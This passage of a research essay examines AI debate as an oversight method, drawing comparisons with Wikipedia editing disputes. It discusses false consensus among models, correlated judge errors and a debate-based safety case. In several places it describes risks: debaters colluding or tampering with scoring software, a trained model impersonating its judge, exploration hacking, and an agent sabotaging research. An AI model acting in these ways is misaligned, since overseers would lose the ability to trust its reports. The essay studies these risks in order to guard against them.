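Here *T* is the share of questions that end in agreement on the right answer, *D* is the share that end in disagreement, and *q* is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two answers. The remaining share, *F*, ends in agreement on the wrong answer and adds nothing. In a debate, *D* is 1 and accuracy is just *q*. If *q* is the same in both procedures, the gain from letting advisers change sides is

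(1 − q)T − qF

In the experiment, roughly 60% of questions ended in agreement on the right answer, 36% in agreement on the wrong one and 4% in disagreement.

| Judge's chance of choosing correctly | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy when advisers may change sides | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 63.2% | −16.8 points |

The new procedure improves accuracy only if the advisers' agreements are right more often than the judge would have been. Each false agreement cancels the gain from one true agreement if the judge can only guess, and the gain from four if the judge would be right in 80 percent of debates. A further test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers fits this. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with the new procedure, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate.

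Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are competent and honest, and say that a dishonest model would cause similar trouble in a debate. Their formula suggests that it could do more harm in their method. Suppose a dishonest adviser never gives up a wrong answer, and an honest one gives in on 30 questions out of 100. Those 30 questions end in agreement on a wrong answer, and only the other 70 reach the judge. A judge who chooses correctly 60 percent of the time would get 42 of those right, compared with 60 if all 100 questions were debated.

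The advisers also need to report lower confidence when they are more likely to be wrong, and there is little sign that they did. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75 and scored the advisers by squared error. An adviser that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when its answer was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. The actual scores were around 0.1 and 0.5, so the advisers were apparently almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

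False agreement also occurs when more than two models confer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models discuss multiple-choice questions over four rounds. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of those (24 percent) all three ended up choosing the same wrong answer. Pressure to agree can make this worse. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three Claude judges to reach a consensus after a debate, the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent.

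Wang and colleagues propose measuring the doubt that remains when models agree on an answer. Each model gives a probability for every option, and the system averages these across the models. It keeps every option whose average is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the right option is kept at least 95 percent of the time. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent, and the models on average give one option 90 percent and another 6 percent. The system keeps both, so a person has to decide, even though all three models prefer the first.

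This flagged 82 percent of the 586 cases in which the models finally agreed on a wrong answer. A simpler rule that sends a question to a person whenever the top probability is too low can catch about as many. Both methods must also send some correct answers to a person, and both need similar questions with known answers to set the threshold. Such questions may be hard to find for tasks that people can't check unaided.

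## Where the comparison between editors and AI debaters holds and where it breaks

From the start, AI researchers have compared AI debate with arguments between people, usually in court. In 2018, Irving and colleagues called existing human debates "a useful analogy" and singled out trials, where experts explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them. They noted that lawyers must argue their client's side, while AI debaters may choose their answers and can even choose the same one. They also noted that competitive debaters lose points for leaving an argument unanswered, while an AI debater can win by exposing a single flaw. They mentioned Wikipedia only as material for a game in which two people argue about a page the judge can't see and may reveal one word of it.

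In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed experiments in which people would play both the debaters and the judge, because AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. In one informal trial on theoretical computer science, a layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who judged the debate identified the liar.

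Irving and Askell warned that debate experiments with human experts can make debate look better than it is. Experts are practiced at telling the truth about their subject but not at lying about it, so an honest debater may win only because the opponent lies badly. Wikipedia's records have less of this problem, because many editors have argued for years for positions they chose and care about. But many Wikipedia disputes lack the known right answer that an experimenter has in a laboratory.

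Other writers have compared AI debate to things other than Wikipedia. Cullen O'Keefe's 2020 post *parallels between ai safety by debate and evidence law* looks at rules that exclude some relevant evidence from court because it tends to mislead jurors. Eli Tyre's *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* (2022) considers public discourse and efficient markets. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reverses the comparison and suggests using methods such as debate to check AI systems that summarize the opinions of thousands of people.

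No study appears to have tested whether findings about Wikipedia editors predict anything about AI debaters. The case for applying those findings depends on how similar the two settings are.

| | Wikipedia disputes | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually the participants, by agreement; sometimes a closer | A human judge or a weaker model |
| Sides | Chosen | Chosen in the original proposal, assigned in most experiments with human judges |
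| Number of parties | Any number | Usually two |
| Equality of skill | Often very unequal | Roughly equal if both debaters are copies of one model |
| Time limits | None on most disputes | A fixed number of short statements |
| Outside sources | Published sources that others can look up | Whatever the rules let debaters reveal |
| Permanence of the record | Wikipedia keeps nearly every version and comment | Each debate is separate, but training changes the model |
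| Later correction | Editors can reopen almost any question | Retraining changes later answers but can't undo an action |
| Pressure to exploit the decider | Varies between editors and builds over years | Built into training, which rewards whatever wins |

A Wikipedia closer can usually read the same sources as the disputants and understand them about as well, while AI debate is meant for judges who can't. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, advice can be guaranteed to help a judge only if at least one adviser is more capable than the judge. Closers are therefore a poor guide to how much debate would help or hurt a much weaker judge.

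### Balanced opponents

Wikipedia articles with politically mixed editors tend to get better quality grades, and Carro and colleagues found that people judged unfamiliar scientific questions better after a debate. Arguing from the first result to the second requires three assumptions. The first is that the opponents want opposite things, which debate ensures by design. The second is that they are about equally able, and using copies of one model makes the debaters more equal than Ruth and Karl are likely to be. The third, that someone can recognize the better argument, is doubtful.

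Tyre adds that one debater can have a harder task than an equally able opponent. Refuting a simple, attractive falsehood may take a short textbook, and every page gives the liar something to attack. A commenter replied that long arguments are more likely to contain a mistake, so a judge should trust them less. That is true on average, but it doesn't help an honest debater whose long argument is right. A better reply is that the debaters only have to discuss the step they disagree about. This works if the honest debater can find that step, but obfuscated arguments prevent that.

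More opposition isn't always better either. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents received instructions ranging from agreeing to disagreeing on every point. They did best with moderately high disagreement. This resembles the finding that diverse groups of editors benefit from arguing about content, while articles whose editors form fixed camps tend to be worse. But such agents usually try to solve a problem together rather than persuade a judge.

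Theory doesn't settle whether discussion among such agents should help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues proved discussion converges on the truth if it starts from a correct answer, while Choi and colleagues argued that it should not improve the answers of identical agents that share information equally. By the second argument, a group that starts out giving the right answer a 60 percent chance will, on average, still give it 60 percent at the end. A judge can improve on this only by rewarding better arguments more often than worse ones.

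### Evidence that others can check

English Wikipedia's articles on fringe subjects moved toward mainstream science as editors tightened the rules on sources. Debate similarly requires that debaters can't fake what they reveal. Irving and colleagues tested debate in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge, which saw only those pixels.

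Given six random pixels from an image, the judge identified the digit 59.4 percent of the time. When one debater argued for the true digit and another for a false one, the honest debater won on 88.9 percent of the images. The liar had to name a digit in advance, but the researchers counted an image as a win for the honest debater only if all nine possible lies failed. When the liar didn't have to commit to one digit, the figure fell to 74.4 percent.

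Debates about a hidden text show a similar benefit. Quanta Magazine reports that in one experiment, AI judges were right 76 percent of the time when the debaters had been trained to persuade, compared with 54 percent of the time without a debate.

Genuine evidence can still mislead. In the digit experiment, the successful lies were mostly about a few digits, such as calling a 4 a 9 or a 5 an 8. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one couldn't reveal empty space to prove that a stroke was missing. Wikipedia's ban on original research has a similar effect when an editor notices something that no source has mentioned. People can fight over such rules on Wikipedia, and DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that the conflict has moved from individual articles to who decides which sources count. AI debaters have no say in the rules, but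 a developer's mistake in writing them could affect every debate.

A more basic worry is that debate is for questions no source can answer, since otherwise the judge could look up the answer. But a source may settle a smaller point that the answer depends on. Irving and Askell give the transcript of a debate about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, a question nobody had a proven answer to. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, though not from a page directly about the question. The honest debater quoted a sentence saying that probabilities always add up to one, and used it to show that the liar's method contradicted itself. A single informal debate can't show how often such a sentence exists.

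Even then, the judge has to tell whether the quotation supports the claim. Wikipedia's sourcing rules may have had the same weakness in the articles on the Holocaust in Poland.

### Limits on length and repetition

Wikipedia limits how often an editor can revert and, in the dispute over Israel and Palestine, how much of an editor's work can be on one subject. Nobody appears to have measured whether these limits improve articles. The evidence for limits is stronger in AI debate, where Kenton and colleagues found that a critic with no word limit won almost every debate, and the solutions then became much less accurate.

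The two kinds of limit solve different problems. Ruth can wear Karl down because he has a job and needs sleep, but AI debaters don't get tired, so a word limit protects the judge rather than the opponent. The closest parallel on Wikipedia is therefore the closer who avoids a long quarrel.

A length limit also cuts off honest explanations. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters could avoid this problem by narrowing a dispute to one contested point. Their rule that exposing one flaw is enough to win should also discourage padding, because each extra argument gives the opponent another target. But they worried that a judge who had seen one of a debater's points refuted might still be swayed by another point that appealed to emotion.

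One proposed way to tell whether a debate is too short is to ask the judge's opinion after different statements. If the opinion is still changing back and forth at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question. Wikipedia doesn't usually record how a closer's opinion changes as they read a discussion.

### Reviewers from outside

Critics inside Croatian Wikipedia could not remove the group that controlled it, but the wider community eventually banned one of the group's leaders. In AI debate, the closest equivalent to this kind of takeover is a judge that reliably accepts certain bad arguments, and the usual remedy is to add more judges.

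Additional judges help only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones. A formula in *SLMJury* shows how this can happen. If the errors of *K* equally good judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two if *ρ* is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a hundred would be worth only about 2.2. Croatian Wikipedia would have gained just as little from more administrators chosen by the same man.

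Reviewers also need something they can judge. In the Croatian case, that may have been the use of fake accounts. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests a test for debate that also doesn't require expertise in the subject. Developers would stop training one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If her score then fell sharply, she had been winning partly because Bob wasn't using his best arguments. On Wikipedia, the equivalent would be bringing a determined new opponent to an article that has gone quiet. The test can expose a weak opponent, but it doesn't show whether the judge is reliable, because Bob might improve his score by fooling the judge.

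### How fast debaters adapt

The camp that prevailed on fringe subjects on Wikipedia took years to gain its advantage. But the model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic was impersonating its judge in most answers less than a third of the way through training.

Tyre uses a market example to explain why competition doesn't prevent this. If people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they get, competing firms will sell lollipops at cost but make too many, because they are meeting demand based on mistaken expectations. Similarly, debaters trained to win will offer whatever persuades the judge and exploit any difference between that and the truth.

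Wikipedia provides little evidence about such intense pressure. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) examined edits to American politicians' pages around the 2024 election and noted that few studies look at how Wikipedia's governance copes during politically sensitive periods. Even a fierce election campaign involves far fewer attempts to persuade one person than a training run does.

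Fast adaptation can also be useful. Kenton and colleagues report that the incentives of debate training overrode prompts meant to make the model misbehave. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it, so it would work for judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the biases of judges below it. They called this threshold only an intuition. If they are right, a modest benefit measured before training could grow or turn into harm once the debaters adapt to the judge.

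### Shared errors and collusion

Copies of one model have learned from the same data, so they may share the same mistakes. *TRACE* (2026) connects this with Robert Aumann's theorem that people who start with the same assumptions and honestly share their conclusions must end up agreeing, whether or not they are right. No one has proved that the theorem applies to language models, but it is a good reason not to treat agreement between two copies as strong evidence that they are right.

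Copies may also fail to disagree when they should. Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to one line of argument, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing the same position in different words.

Another danger is collusion, in which both debaters know a claim is false and neither objects. The main protection is that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both for honesty but pointed out that the debaters could then earn the reward by telling lies that fit together. A debater might also tamper with the scoring software so that both always win.

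"AI Safety via Debate" suggests letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. This would make an intentional lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to prove to the judge. Wikipedia editors can't read each other's minds, so debaters that are copies of the same model have an advantage here. But seeing an opponent's activations won't reveal a mistake that both debaters sincerely believe.

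The judge might collude too if it is a model trained to imitate human verdicts. UK AISI suggests showing that such a judge can't deceive, but this may not be possible for more capable judges.

### What editing records could add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), UK AISI's researchers imagine a company that uses an AI agent to do AI research. The agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacenter. The argument that this is safe makes four main claims:

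1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

For the fourth claim, the researchers assume that every mistake does as much damage as possible. If 1 percent of an agent's 1,000 actions are mistakes, it makes about ten. The company is fairly safe if sabotaging the research takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes five.

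Wikipedia's records could help most with the second claim, which requires that human judges not make large systematic errors. UK AISI expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Closed requests for comment contain thousands of human verdicts on written arguments. Researchers could select the verdicts on factual questions that later evidence settled and look for the kinds of argument that misled closers. They would have to allow for closers who correctly applied the sourcing rules to sources that were wrong. The results also might not apply to AI research, where UK AISI expects moral and emotional bias to be less common than elsewhere.

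The same records could show how often an opponent or a closer notices that an argument uses a word in two different senses. Suppose Ruth counts every armed clash to reach 160 wars, but means only wars between states when she says that the UN exists to prevent war. A judge who sees just one of these steps would miss the change. UK AISI's researchers acknowledge this weakness in prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind. Talk pages presumably contain many such arguments.

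The second claim also requires stability, meaning that small doubts about the parts of an argument don't overturn its conclusion. UK AISI had no evidence for this assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, but it covers the same stable problems, so it still relies on the assumption. Researchers could check how often removing one source would reverse an article's conclusion, but they would mostly learn about encyclopedia articles.

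Editing records provide almost no evidence about the first claim, which is about how AI training works. One danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain successful arguments so that training won't reinforce them. Editors sometimes hold back a good argument, but not to prevent its success from changing how they think. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that research on scalable oversight has largely ignored how to ensure that a model learns the correct answers at all.

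The third claim seems closer to how Wikipedia works, since people keep correcting articles after publication. But Wikipedia relies on other people to correct an editor's mistakes, while the sketch relies on retraining the system that made them. The fourth claim depends on what the agent can do from inside the datacenter, which we can't learn from records of editing.

UK AISI's researchers say that their argument is not strong with current techniques. They also limit it to low-stakes uses, because the third and fourth claims fail when a few mistakes can cause a disaster before anyone retrains the model. Irving and Askell hoped that an AI system in doubt could usually do nothing and wait for people to deliberate. Wikipedia has a similar default, since a disputed addition can stay out of an article until editors agree on it. But waiting isn't always possible, as in Irving and Askell's example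 of a car whose brakes have failed and which has to swerve left or right at once.
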